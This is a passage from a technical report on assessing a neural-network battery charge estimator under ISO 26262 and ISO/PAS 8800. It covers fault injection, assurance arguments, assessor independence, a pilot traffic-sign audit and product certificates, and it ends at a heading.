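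The researchers altered the scaled readings in the test data before giving them to the network. Each reading has 64 bits. The first bit gives the sign, the next 11 are the exponent, which sets the number's size in powers of two, and the remaining 52 hold its digits. In each experiment, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. They tested bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, for a total of 62 × 3 × 2 = 372 faults. They left out the first two bits because a fault there could produce a number large enough to cause an error in the program.

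For each fault, they compared the estimates from the altered readings with the network's estimates from the original ones. They used the root mean square error, which squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large differences count more.

Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Faults in the exponent mattered most, and the effect of faults in the digits fell steeply from one bit to the next. A fault changes a reading by less than 0.1 per cent from bit 22 onwards, a range that includes 43 of the 62 bits for each input. Tolerating most of the faults would therefore be weak evidence that the network is robust.

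The size of a fault in the readings did not predict its effect on the estimate. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the other two inputs, but the faults in temperature changed the estimates least, so an analysis of the sensor errors alone would have ranked the faults wrongly. Skoglund and colleagues suggest that the network gives its inputs different weights.

The researchers also examined where in the discharge cycle the errors were largest, using exponent bits fixed at 1:

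| Input | Bit with the largest effect | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 11 | Below about 44 per cent charge |
| Current | 12 | Above about 72.6 per cent charge |
| Temperature | 12 | Below 32.9 per cent charge |

The limit for voltage comes from the way computers store numbers. When the scaled voltage is between 0.5 and 1, bit 11 is already 1, so fixing it at 1 changes nothing. When the voltage falls below 0.5 during discharge, the bit becomes 0, and fixing it at 1 multiplies the reading by four, so 0.4 becomes 1.6. With scaling limits of 2.8 and 4.2 volts, 3.36 volts becomes 5.04. A different scaling would move the point at which the errors begin, so an assessor should not conclude that voltage faults are harmless above 44 per cent.

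A range check would catch a reading of 5.04 volts. Faults that fix a bit at 0 are harder to detect. For example, if bit 10 is stuck at 0, a scaled voltage of 0.8 becomes 0.05, which turns 3.92 volts into a plausible 2.87. The network would probably then estimate that the cell is nearly empty, and underestimating the charge is the dangerous error during charging. The charge ranges in the table cover only bits fixed at 1, which raise the voltage reading and so probably the charge estimate.

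### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers trained the network on only six discharge cycles and injected faults only during discharge. They point out that an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge could still be too low when charging begins. The concern is reasonable, but they did not test it, so an assessor can't use the results as evidence about overcharging.

The comparison with the network's own estimates also hides errors from before the fault. Suppose the true charge is 80 per cent and the network estimates 74 from the original readings. If a fault lowers the estimate to 72, the experiment records a change of two points, although the estimate is now eight points too low. If a fault instead raises the estimate to 80, the experiment records a change of six points, although the estimate is now correct.

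The root mean square error is also the same whether an estimate is ten points too low or ten points too high. For the overcharging hazard, the developers should report how far each estimate falls below the true charge.

The injected faults represent only some of those that occur in cars. A battery's measuring circuit usually supplies whole numbers with far fewer than 64 bits, which the scaling code converts later. A stuck bit in the scaled number therefore resembles a memory fault in the computer more than a broken sensor. A stuck bit is still worth testing, but a sensor that freezes or drifts may have a different effect.

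Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor needs to detect such input errors, but they did not test whether it does. The next experiment should run charging sessions on the complete system, including its monitor, with a laboratory measurement of the true charge. The developers could freeze the voltage reading while the cell fills, make the current sensor read half an ampere too low, and hold the temperature reading at 25 °C while the cells are at 0 °C. If the cells become dangerous at 110 per cent of capacity, the system would pass if charging stopped before then. A charger that fills the battery in an hour takes six minutes to go from 100 to 110 per cent, so the test also has to measure how quickly the system reacts.

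### Dividing sensor failures between monitor and network

Part 5 of ISO 26262, which covers hardware, lists safety measures for sensors. Skoglund and colleagues assigned each one to the monitor or the network to decide what evidence the design needs. Arranged by failure mode, the result is:

| Failure mode | Conventional measures for the monitor | Evidence needed for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Comparison of redundant inputs, correlation between sensors, plausibility checks | Test patterns with known answers |
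| Stuck at a plausible value | Comparison of redundant inputs | Monitoring during operation, and test patterns |
| Oscillation | Correlation between sensors | Monitoring during operation |
| Out of range | Plausibility checks | Correct response to invalid readings |

Engineers can test the monitor's measures with established methods, including fault injection and tests based on field experience. For the network, they need the methods and processes of ISO/PAS 8800. All four failure modes appear in both columns, so an assessor who saw only the monitor's test report would lack the network evidence for each.

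A test pattern for the battery could be a stored sequence of 300 readings that the car feeds to the network at every start. If the output differs from the one recorded at release, something has changed, perhaps a weight in memory. But the pattern can reveal an error present since training only if the developers compare the output with the true charge of the cell that produced the readings.

The RISE experiment provides a small part of this evidence. It shows how much stuck bits in the inputs can distort the estimate, but not whether the system would detect a stuck or oscillating estimate or respond correctly to an invalid reading. The researchers plan to study further failure modes on the network's side.

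### Building the assurance argument

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to connect their evidence to the safety claim in an assurance argument. Many use the Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Hawkins builds the argument for the sign detector in five parts, covering the safety requirements, the model requirements, the data, the choice of model and the verification results.

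For the battery, the main claim could be that no wrong estimate causes the car to charge its cells beyond their safe limit. Four smaller claims would support it:

1. An estimate that is at most five points too low cannot lead to overcharging. The evidence comes from tests on the cells and an analysis of the controller.
2. The network stays within this margin in all permitted conditions, except at an accepted rate. The evidence comes from the verification tests.
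3. The car detects invalid readings and missing estimates, and stops charging. The evidence comes from fault injection on the complete system.
4. The monitor stops the charging if the estimate is still too low. The evidence comes from tests of the monitor and the analysis of dependent failures.

Each claim relies on assumptions that also need support. If the developers put all this support in the same diagram, a reader may lose track of how the car prevents the accident. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed separating the safety argument from a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument. The two connect at "assurance claim points", marks in the diagram that show where the developers separately justify confidence in an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence.

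The battery argument could have these claim points:

| Part of the argument | What needs separate support | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Safe limit of the cells (claim 1) | The tested cells represent those in production | Tests on several production batches |
| Permitted conditions (claim 2) | The list includes everything that strongly affects the error | The HAZOP and charging records from earlier cars |
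| Verification results (claim 2) | The "true" charge is accurate, and the training data include none of the test cells | Calibration records and cell serial numbers |
| Injected faults (claim 3) | The faults resemble those in real cars | Analysis of returned sensors and circuits |

Hawkins (2025) says in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that everything in the risk argument must have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to the hazard. The five-point margin belongs in the risk argument because the controller relies on it. The training of the laboratory staff only affects how far an assessor can trust the labels, so it belongs in the confidence argument.

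Hawkins also wants developers to look for challenges to each claim as they write it. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded estimate 12 points below the true charge. An undercutting challenge only removes the support for a claim. For example, if the test cells also appeared in the training data, the network might still be accurate, but the test would not be good evidence of its accuracy.

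This search counters confirmation bias, the tendency to collect evidence for a conclusion already reached. Hawkins cites the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, warn that developers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. They recommend developing the argument together with the system. If the developers had drafted the battery argument early, they would have seen that claim 2 needs charging data while they could still plan the recordings.

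An assessor should ask for both the finished argument and the challenges to it that the developers considered. If no recorded challenge led to a new test or a design change, the developers probably did not look hard enough.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Claim points explain in words why someone should trust a claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose attaching numbers instead. Their method gives each claim three values that add up to one: belief that it is true, disbelief and uncertainty. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, the values are

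belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

They apply this to a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66 per cent. These results give the claim about the network's performance a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then increase the uncertainty because they know too little about the dataset's quality.

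This method makes it easier than claim points do to combine many pieces of evidence and to see which claims have little support. But the first result measures how often the network detects a cone, not how confident anyone should be that it meets its safety requirement. The formula gives a belief of 0.956 whether the requirement is to detect 90 or 99 per cent of cones, even though these results make it almost certain that the network would meet the first requirement and fail the second. It would be better to calculate the probability that the true detection rate is at least the required rate.

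The low uncertainty also depends on counting every cone as a separate observation. If the 2,440 cones came from 61 scenes with 40 in each, and the network tended to find or miss all the cones in a scene together, the number of independent observations would be closer to 61. The uncertainty would then be 2 ÷ 63 = 0.03, about 40 times as high. The researchers' adjustment for data quality can allow for such problems, but somebody has to choose its size and justify it, which a claim point already requires.

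The method is more useful for following a claim after release. Herd and colleagues count how often the detector misses more than a set share of the cones in a frame. Belief in the claim rises while no violations occur and drops immediately when one does. They demonstrated this in a simulator, where the true position of every cone is known. A battery allows a similar check on real roads, at least for cells whose voltage changes clearly with charge. After the car has stood for several hours, it can compare the network's estimate of the charge with a second estimate from the resting voltage.

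## Choosing an assessor: independence and competence

The assurance argument and its evidence come from people who want the battery estimator to go into production. ISO 26262 therefore requires other people to check the work. It specifies how independent of the developers they must be, but is much less specific about what they must know.

### Four levels of independence

ISO 26262 defines the independence levels in Part 2 (ISO, 2018). They concern the separation between people in an organisation, not the independence between technical elements that ASIL decomposition requires.

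- **I0:** the check is recommended. If the company carries it out, the checker must not be the person who created the work.
- **I1:** the check is mandatory, and again the checker must not be the person who created the work.
- **I2:** the check is mandatory, and the checker must come from outside the team that created the work, so the two may not report to the same direct superior.
- **I3:** the check is mandatory, and the checker must be independent of the department that created the work in management, resources and release authority.

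The level depends on the check and the ASIL:

| Confirmation measure | QM | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the impact analysis (whether the item is new or modified, and what follows for safety) | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety plan | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Reviews of the functional and technical safety concepts (how the design will achieve the safety goals) | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
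| Review of the safety analyses and dependent failure analyses | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case (the argument that the item is safe, with its evidence) | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Reviews of the integration and test strategy and of the safety validation specification | – | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Functional safety audit | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |

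A dash means that ISO neither requires the check nor recommends for or against it.

Even I3 does not require an assessor from outside the company. Suppose a carmaker has a battery department and a central safety department, whose heads both report to the board. An engineer from the safety department can assess the estimator at ASIL D under ISO 26262 if the battery project does not control her budget and she does not answer to whoever releases the product. She and the developers still work for the same company, which loses money if the car is late.

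The overcharging hazard is provisionally classified as ASIL C, so its assessor needs only I2 independence. A colleague in the same department could qualify if he reports to a different team leader. If the hazard were classified as ASIL D, the carmaker would need someone from another department.

The hazard analysis needs an I3 reviewer regardless of the resulting class. This is sensible, because a team that wrongly rated overcharging as QM would otherwise face almost no later checks.

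An assessor must be independent of the item's developers and project management, but a reviewer of the safety case must be independent only of the people who wrote it. Read literally, this would let the engineer who trained the network review the safety case as long as another team had written it, but a carmaker should not allow that.

Confirmation measures normally keep the ASIL of the safety goal. But if the developers have already decomposed requirements in the functional safety concept, the review of the technical safety concept may use the resulting lower ASIL.

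For a learned estimator, the table's biggest gap is that it has no row for datasets. ISO wrote it for conventional projects, so it sets no independence level specifically for reviewing the training data. The assessment must cover every work product the safety plan requires, but the assessor may choose how closely to examine each one, and ISO singles out those in the table for particular attention. The carmaker should therefore list the dataset requirements, the dataset analysis and the verification data in the safety plan, and assign each an independent reviewer at the level that applies to the safety case.

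### What ISO requires an assessor to know

Part 2 requires a company to ensure that everyone involved in the safety work has sufficient skills, competence and qualifications for their responsibilities. ISO suggests a training programme and lets the company consider earlier experience, such as knowledge of the item. The company may set its own criteria. The clause names no certificate or examination for assessors and no accreditation for their employers.

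Kugler Maag Cie, a German consultancy, interprets the clause the same way in its guide *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018*. The firm nevertheless holds accreditation for such assessments from DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body.

ISO 26262 also sets a more demanding requirement indirectly. When assessors judge whether a project has achieved the standard's objectives, they must consider the state of the art in technical solutions and the relevant engineering knowledge at the time of development. For this estimator, that includes machine learning and lithium-ion cells. A carmaker could hardly defend choosing an assessor who knew about neither. It must also keep evidence of how it manages competence, and a customer can ask to see that evidence.

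ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause of about a page on evaluating the assurance argument and another on re-evaluating it periodically while the cars are in use. No clause or annex is specifically about the evaluator's independence or qualifications. But a carmaker that also claims to comply with ISO 26262 still has to apply that standard's independence table. The estimator's assurance argument supports the safety case for the whole item, so the argument's evaluator should have at least the independence the table requires, which is I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The carmaker should record the required level in the safety plan before the evaluation begins.

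### Mistakes that a functional safety specialist could miss

Kugler Maag Cie warn that assessors are not product specialists and cannot check work products and software as carefully as the developers' own reviews and tests should. An assessor can rely on those reviews for ordinary code, but has to judge the network's data, training and tests more directly. This takes knowledge of statistics, datasets, training software and batteries, and an assessor who lacks any of these could miss a dangerous mistake.

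Suppose the carmaker allows dangerously low readings in at most five of every 10,000 charging sessions, and wants this shown with 95 per cent confidence. In a test of 10,000 sessions, three have such readings. The developers investigate, find a loose laboratory sensor in each case and exclude all three sessions. With no failures left, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, so the network passes. If the three failures had counted, the limit would have been about 7.8 in 10,000 and the network would have failed. Each exclusion may be justified, but the developers checked for loose sensors only where the result was bad. The same fault could have hidden dangerous readings in the other 9,997 sessions. An assessor who knows statistics would insist on the same sensor check for all 10,000 sessions.

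A dataset can have a similar problem. The developers' summary might list the required 60 charging sessions with aged cells. Someone who opened the files could find that the laboratory had recorded only three sessions and that a script had produced the other 57 by adding a little noise to those three. The dataset would then give the network very little information about how aged cells differ from one another.

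Training software can use data in ways that the documents do not mention. Many training programs stop automatically when the error on a separate dataset no longer falls. If the developers use the verification data as that dataset, it helps select the final weights, although the program never adjusts the weights to fit it. The developers could truthfully write that they had not trained on the verification data, and an assessor who did not know how training stops would probably accept this.

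An assessor needs to understand cells to catch the last mistake. After a discharge, a cell's voltage takes hours to rise to its resting value. Suppose the laboratory measures the voltage after ten minutes, when it is still 40 millivolts too low, and uses that reading to calculate the "true" charge. If the cell's resting voltage changes by 8 millivolts per percentage point of charge, the calculated charge is five points too low. An estimate nine points below the real charge then appears to be only four points too low and passes a five-point limit.

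In all these cases the documents could be complete and consistent, so an assessor who checked only the paperwork would find nothing wrong.

### Ways to supply the missing knowledge

Few people have all these skills, so a team is the obvious solution. ISO allows a company to appoint several assessors and an assessor to appoint assistants. An assistant needs only I1 independence, even at ASIL D, but the assessor must check the assistant's input for bias and remains responsible for the result. One of the carmaker's own battery chemists could therefore explain how long a cell's voltage takes to settle, provided she did not create the work under assessment.

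This arrangement works less well for statistics, because a lead assessor who does not understand confidence limits cannot tell whether an assistant's analysis is biased. The carmaker should appoint the statistician as a second assessor with full independence, and use assistants mainly for facts that the assessors can check.

A team also needs a way to divide the work. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) uses a high-risk automotive system as an example to map the obligations of the EU's AI Act to technical and organisational controls, grouped under data, model, processes and final product. For the estimator, different specialists could assess the data and the model, and the functional safety assessor could cover the processes and the complete charging system.

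Another option is to hire an accredited organisation. Accreditation means that a national body such as DAkkS has examined the organisation's competence and impartiality for a stated range of work.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine a particular product or design and often rely on professional judgement, so it suits the assessment of a single estimator. But an accredited inspector is not always a third party. The 2012 edition distinguishes type A bodies, which are independent of everyone with an interest in the product, from types B and C, which can belong to the company that makes it. A carmaker that wants an outside opinion should ask for a type A body.

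ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. It bars them from consulting for their certification clients, and someone who did not carry out the evaluation must make the certification decision. This second judgement is useful where so much depends on interpretation. But a certification body also needs stated requirements to certify against, and ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general threshold for acceptable risk. Somebody would have to add criteria for the estimator's error rate and data. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a draft of the planned standard ISO/IEC 42007 on AI systems, could help whoever designs such a scheme, as it includes an annex on the competence that conformity assessment requires.

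Testing companies already sell assessments for this market. SGS's *Introducing ISO PAS 8800 Functional Safety for AI in Road Vehicles* (2025), for example, offers a framework that combines ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Before hiring one of these companies, a carmaker should check the scope of its accreditation, because accreditation for ISO 26262 does not automatically cover ISO/PAS 8800. It should also ask whether the service examines the product or only the process. Audi's *Automotive Security* (2025) reports that an outside technical service, ATEEL, confirmed that the company's development process meets ISO 26262. Such confirmation is useful information about a company, but it would not show whether a particular network underestimates the charge of cold cells.

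Certificates for individuals are easier to obtain. They show that someone has completed a course or passed an exam, perhaps one that covered only conventional functional safety. A carmaker can instead write its own criteria, starting from *AI in QM* (2026), a volume by the German car industry association VDA. It sets out AI competences for particular roles, but it covers AI in quality management, such as visual inspection in factories, rather than AI in the car. A practical test would be better evidence than either. The carmaker could give candidates a small battery dataset and a test report containing several deliberate mistakes, and see how many they find.

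### A pilot audit of a traffic-sign network

Some organisations have begun to design audits specifically for automotive AI. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI and its partners, called for audit methods that could give guarantees about the trustworthiness of such systems. In December 2022, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, which shares its initials with the British standards body) published the final results of a preparatory project. According to *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the aim was to develop requirements, test methods and tools for assessing the risks of AI in cars.

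The office worked with the car parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik to write 50 requirements, and the team graded each one by ASIL, as ISO 26262's method tables do. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes how they tried out three of the requirements.

They first compared ten possible uses of AI, including lane keeping and collision avoidance, and chose a traffic-sign assistant because it was simple and needed few resources. They trained the network themselves on a public dataset with 43 classes of German signs. It only classified signs, on the assumption that another program had already found them in the camera image. For each requirement, the team set any necessary parameters, described the audit procedure and gave a verdict:

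| Requirement | How the team checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Simulated heavy rain on 2,580 images, with a required accuracy above 90 per cent | About 79 per cent: fail |
| The training, test and evaluation data are independent | Examined the documentation, code and data | Pass |
| Someone can explain the network's decisions | Used a program to highlight the most influential parts of 60 images per class | Pass |

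In a second version of the worst-case test, Alagarswamy and colleagues replaced the rain with an attack that alters pixels to mislead the network. Accuracy fell to about 21 per cent, so the network failed again. They note that physical attacks, such as changes to the sign itself, are a greater threat on the road.

The measurement of the failure in rain is convincing. If the images are independent, sampling error is less than two percentage points either way, far too little to explain a gap of 11. But the team left domain experts to judge whether the simulated rain resembles real rain, and the 90 per cent threshold was only an example.

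A pass in this test would have been weaker evidence, because a network that misclassified every stop sign but got everything else right would still score 97.7 per cent (42 ÷ 43) if each class had the same number of images. An assessor should require a separate result for each safety-relevant sign, just as the battery estimator needs one for each combination of temperature, age and current.

Passing the explainability requirement is weak evidence. The team concluded that the network relied on the sign because the highlighted areas were in the centre of the images. But the images are cropped around the signs, so the sign is almost always in the centre. The highlighting cannot show whether the network distinguishes a 30 from an 80, and a network that failed badly in rain still met the requirement.

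All three requirements were "highly recommended" at every ASIL from A to D, so the grading made no difference for them. The team also assumed that the sign assistant was ASIL A, a class for which ISO 26262 requires no functional safety assessment.

The pilot shows that auditors can turn a general requirement into a test with a clear verdict, and that a network can fail such a test. Because the auditors and the developers were the same people, it could not show how an audit works when their interests differ, for example when auditors have to ask a reluctant supplier for data or delay a product. Alagarswamy and colleagues planned to try the remaining requirements, use real hardware and audit systems from industry. B2B Cyber Security, a German news site, describes a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, that aims to produce concrete test criteria. For the battery estimator, an assessor can use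 the same three-step procedure but would need to write new requirements for a network that outputs a percentage.

The name of a scheme also gives little information about who performed the audit. For example, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes a specification that allows both self-assessment and third-party assessment.

### In-house or outside?

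An in-house assessor usually knows more about the project than an external one. She may have heard that the laboratory repeated a test series or that an earlier version of the network failed in the cold, and she can ask the battery team in person. ISO entitles every assessor to the relevant information, tools and support from the developers, and lets assessors decide how deeply to examine each topic. But an external assessor with a few days on site has to know what to ask for.

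An in-house assessor's weakness is that the carmaker decides her salary and promotion. ISO's list of signs of a poor safety culture includes undue influence on assessors, "stacking the deck" when forming review groups, and penalizing dissent in performance reviews. A carmaker that uses its own assessors should be able to show who evaluates their performance and what happened the last time one of them rejected a product.

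Outside assessors depend on the carmaker too, because it usually pays them. Kugler Maag Cie say that payment must never depend on a positive report. This removes the most direct incentive to approve, but an assessor may still hope for the next contract. Some firms also sell other services to the same customers. DNV's *Automotive functional safety assessment (ISO 26262)* advertises gap analysis, training and certification of personnel along with independent confirmation measures. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* carries a notice that the company cannot provide consultancy to medical device customers for whom it acts as an officially designated certifier. The independence levels in ISO 26262 contain no such ban, so one department of a firm could help write the safety plan and another could review it. A carmaker can prohibit this in the contract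 or hire a body that follows ISO/IEC 17065.

Neither kind of assessor can stop production. Both can recommend rejection, after which the company must correct the problems and have the assessment repeated, but someone else decides whether to release the product. ISO does not require the same assessor to repeat the assessment, so a carmaker could look for a more lenient assessor. The new assessor must consider the recommendations from the previous assessment, but this helps only if the carmaker hands them over.

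For ordinary software, detailed lists of methods limit how much an assessor's bias can affect the result. For the battery network, the assessor has to judge whether the data are representative, whether the error rate is acceptable and whether the substitutes for code inspection are good enough. Company pressure can affect each of these judgements, and a colleague from another team, which is all I2 requires, would find it hard to resist. If the network keeps an ASIL C or D requirement, the carmaker should therefore appoint an outside lead assessor and let its own battery specialists assist. If an independent monitor has taken over the whole requirement, an in-house assessor from another department is easier to justify, because the decisive evidence then concerns the monitor, which is simple enough to check with conventional methods.

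The contract should give an outside assessor as much knowledge as a colleague would have. It should provide the raw recordings, a log of every network version the developers tried, any earlier assessment reports, and a copy of the network to run on readings of the assessor's choice. ISO recommends planning the assessment by the start of system-level development. For this estimator, the assessor should begin before the laboratory records its data, while adding charging sessions to the test plan still costs little.

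## Reaching a verdict and keeping it valid when the model changes

An assessment ends with a recommendation about one version of one product. If the developers later retrain the battery network, or the cells age until they behave differently from those in the training data, the assessor's reasons for accepting the estimator may no longer hold.

### Planning the work and getting access

According to Kugler Maag Cie, customers who ask for a functional safety assessment often want something else, such as a gap analysis, a process audit or a review of a few documents. The carmaker and the assessor should therefore agree on which product will be judged, how much of it is new, what its highest ASIL is and how complete the evidence is. They should also agree on whether the price covers a second look after minor corrections.

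For a new product, the consultancy advises carmakers to hold three interim assessments before the final one. The first follows the hazard analysis and safety plan, the second follows the safety concept, and the third takes place when the electronics are running in pre-series cars. The first assessment is also the time to examine the dataset requirements.

Before visiting the developers, the assessor reads the safety plan, the agreements with suppliers, the impact analysis, the safety concept and the safety case. She then interviews the developers about each relevant part of ISO 26262 and examines their evidence. She evaluates their arguments but doesn't supply missing ones. If they can't explain why 600 charging sessions are enough, she should record that, even if she can think of a reason herself. If she supplied the reason, she would be judging her own argument.

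For the network, she also has to work with the data and the weights. She can start by calculating a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, to check that the file in the car is the one the developers tested. She can then recalculate the main test results from the raw recordings with her own script, and run the network on readings she has chosen. If a supplier refuses to hand over the weights, she can still test the released network by feeding her readings into a production control unit and recording the estimates.

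The master's thesis *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026, Chalmers University of Technology) counts 49 mandatory requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. A developer who claims conformity must meet all of them, so an assessor can use them as a checklist. But several call for a justification, and the assessor still has to decide whether it is convincing.

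The assessor's report lists the documents she examined, with their versions, and makes clear whether each statement is a comment, an agreement or a deviation from a criterion. It ends with one of three recommendations:

- **Acceptance:** the product meets the objectives of ISO 26262 without conditions.
- **Conditional acceptance:** the assessor believes that the product is safe, but only under stated conditions.
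- **Rejection:** the assessor is not convinced that the product is safe.

### A sample assessment of the battery estimator

In a fictional example, a carmaker wants to release a neural network estimator that its developers trained on charging data. A voltage monitor with its own measuring circuit can open the charging switch. The carmaker has not used decomposition, so the estimator and the monitor both have an ASIL C requirement to prevent overcharging.

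The carmaker allows the network to read more than five points too low in at most one charging session in 200. This limit applies to every combination of five temperature bands and four age bands. The monitor may miss at most one in 3,000 of these low readings. If a session lasts eight hours and the two elements fail independently, the rate of dangerous readings that nothing stops is

(1 ÷ 200) ÷ 8 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

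which matches the limit derived earlier from an acceptable number of injuries.

The assessor makes five findings:

| Subject | Finding | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The test report covers version 12 of the network, but the release contains version 13 | Deviation |
| Charging in the cold | The list of known insufficiencies says that estimates are unreliable below 0 °C, but the controller allows charging down to −5 °C | Deviation |
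| Old, cold cells | The other 19 combinations each have 600 sessions without a dangerously low reading, but this one has only 60 | Deviation |
| Monitor | It stopped charging in time in 9,000 simulated runs and 60 runs with real cells | Agreement |
| Cars in service | The monitoring plan does not say who will examine the data or which results require action | Deviation |

The assessor compared fingerprints and found that the tests had been run on version 12, not the version in the release. The developers had since retrained the network with recordings from a second cell factory. Its average error hardly changed, so they did not repeat the tests, and there is no evidence of how often the network in the release gives dangerously low readings.

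The temperature mismatch arose between two teams. The AI team reported the limitation to the charging system's developers, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires, but those developers did not change the controller. An assessor who examined only the AI system would have found nothing wrong.

The network gave no dangerous readings in 60 sessions with old cells in the cold. This shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of dangerous readings is at most 3 ÷ 60, or 5 per cent, and that upper limit is ten times the permitted rate. The network may be good enough, but the carmaker has not yet shown it.

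The monitor's results remain valid after the version change. The test engineers held the estimate at 80 per cent while the charger ran, so the outcome did not depend on the network's weights.

These findings support rejecting the estimator. The assessor has no test results yet for version 13, the network that customers would receive. A more lenient assessor might accept the estimator on condition that the carmaker tests version 13 before production, but conditional acceptance still requires the assessor to believe that the product is safe.

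The carmaker then raises the minimum charging temperature to 0 °C. The verification team runs version 13 on all 11,460 recordings, which the developers have never seen, and finds no dangerously low readings. One such reading in any combination's 600 sessions would have raised the upper limit on its failure rate to 4.7 ÷ 600, or about 0.8 per cent, and version 13 would have failed in that combination.

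In the repeated assessment, the assessor recommends acceptance with two conditions:

1. The car must warm cells with less than 80 per cent of their original capacity to at least 9 °C, the top of the coldest band, before charging them. The carmaker may remove this restriction after 540 more sessions without a dangerously low reading.
2. The carmaker must name the person responsible for monitoring, and set the limits that require action, before it delivers the first car.

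The first condition is easy for the carmaker to accept because new cars do not have cells that old. The car's software enforces the condition, so it will still apply in five years even if everyone has left the project.

### How to read a certificate

A positive assessment report is not a safety certificate for the product, as Kugler Maag Cie point out. Certificates are shorter and easier to advertise, and they can cover a product, a process or a person. SGS (2025) offers all three kinds. DEKRA, a German testing organisation, has issued ISO 8800 training certificates to specialists at the supplier United Automotive Electronics.

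Companies have announced at least four certificates under ISO/PAS 8800 itself:

| Recipient | Issuer | Announced | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUNIK, a safety technology company | DEKRA | April 2025 | Development process |
| Geely Auto, a carmaker | SGS-TÜV Saar | June 2025 by Geely, August 2025 by SGS | Safety process |
| Synopsys, a supplier of chip designs | SGS-TÜV Saar | March 2026 | A circuit design that protects data on the car's internal network |
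| Dongfeng, a carmaker | TÜV Rheinland | August 2026 | Management processes of its development and research centre |

None of the four covers a trained model.

Three of these announcements claim a world first. MUNIK (2025) calls its certificate the world's first under ISO/PAS 8800, although the headline calls it only DEKRA's first. Just over three months later, SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025) called Geely's the world's first for AI safety process compliance. That claim is hard to defend because MUNIK's certificate also covered a process. A second SGS announcement, *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025), calls Geely the first car manufacturer to receive such a certificate, which is compatible with MUNIK's claim. Synopsys claims the first product certificate. TÜV Rheinland (2026) calls Dongfeng's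 certificate only the first it has issued.

Even the issuer of a certificate can be unclear. MarkLines' *Geely becomes first global automaker to achieve ISO/PAS 8800 certification* says DAkkS issued Geely's, whereas SGS says SGS-TÜV Saar did. SGS's account is more plausible because DAkkS accredits certification bodies.

Geely received its certificate after auditors confirmed, over several audits, that its new safety process conforms to ISO/PAS 8800. This is useful to a customer because a company without a process for checking its datasets is unlikely to check them well. But like Audi's confirmation under ISO 26262, the certificate provides no evidence about any particular network. If Geely supplied the battery estimator, an assessor could spend less time on Geely's general procedures but would still need the recordings, weights and test results.

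Synopsys's certificate covers a product that only carries data to the AI. In *World First*, Synopsys's own announcement, Suriyanarayanan (2026) says that the design protects the data and preserves predictable timing. The listed features, such as encryption to an established network standard, do not include a trained model. If the battery's readings travelled through this circuit, the certificate could support a claim that they arrive unaltered and on time, but not any claim about the estimate that the network calculates from them.

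Synopsys supplies the certified design with a safety analysis, a safety manual, an assurance argument and the assessment report. Anyone offered a certified component should ask for these documents. TÜV Rheinland says that ISO/PAS 8800's requirements "are not always clearly defined", so two certification bodies may interpret them differently. The assessment report should show which interpretation the certifier used.

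A useful certificate for the battery network would identify the exact version by its fingerprint. It would also state the safety requirement and its ASIL, the type of cell, the permitted temperatures and ages, and the assumptions that the rest of the car must meet. A certificate that names only the company and the standard is probably a process certificate.

Certificates may also make the specification seem more widely applied than it is. For their thesis, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 industry professionals and researchers. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but the thesis found no formal application of it. Two thirds of the interviewees worked in Sweden, so the finding may not hold for China, where three of the four certificate holders are based.

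### New rules for automated driving

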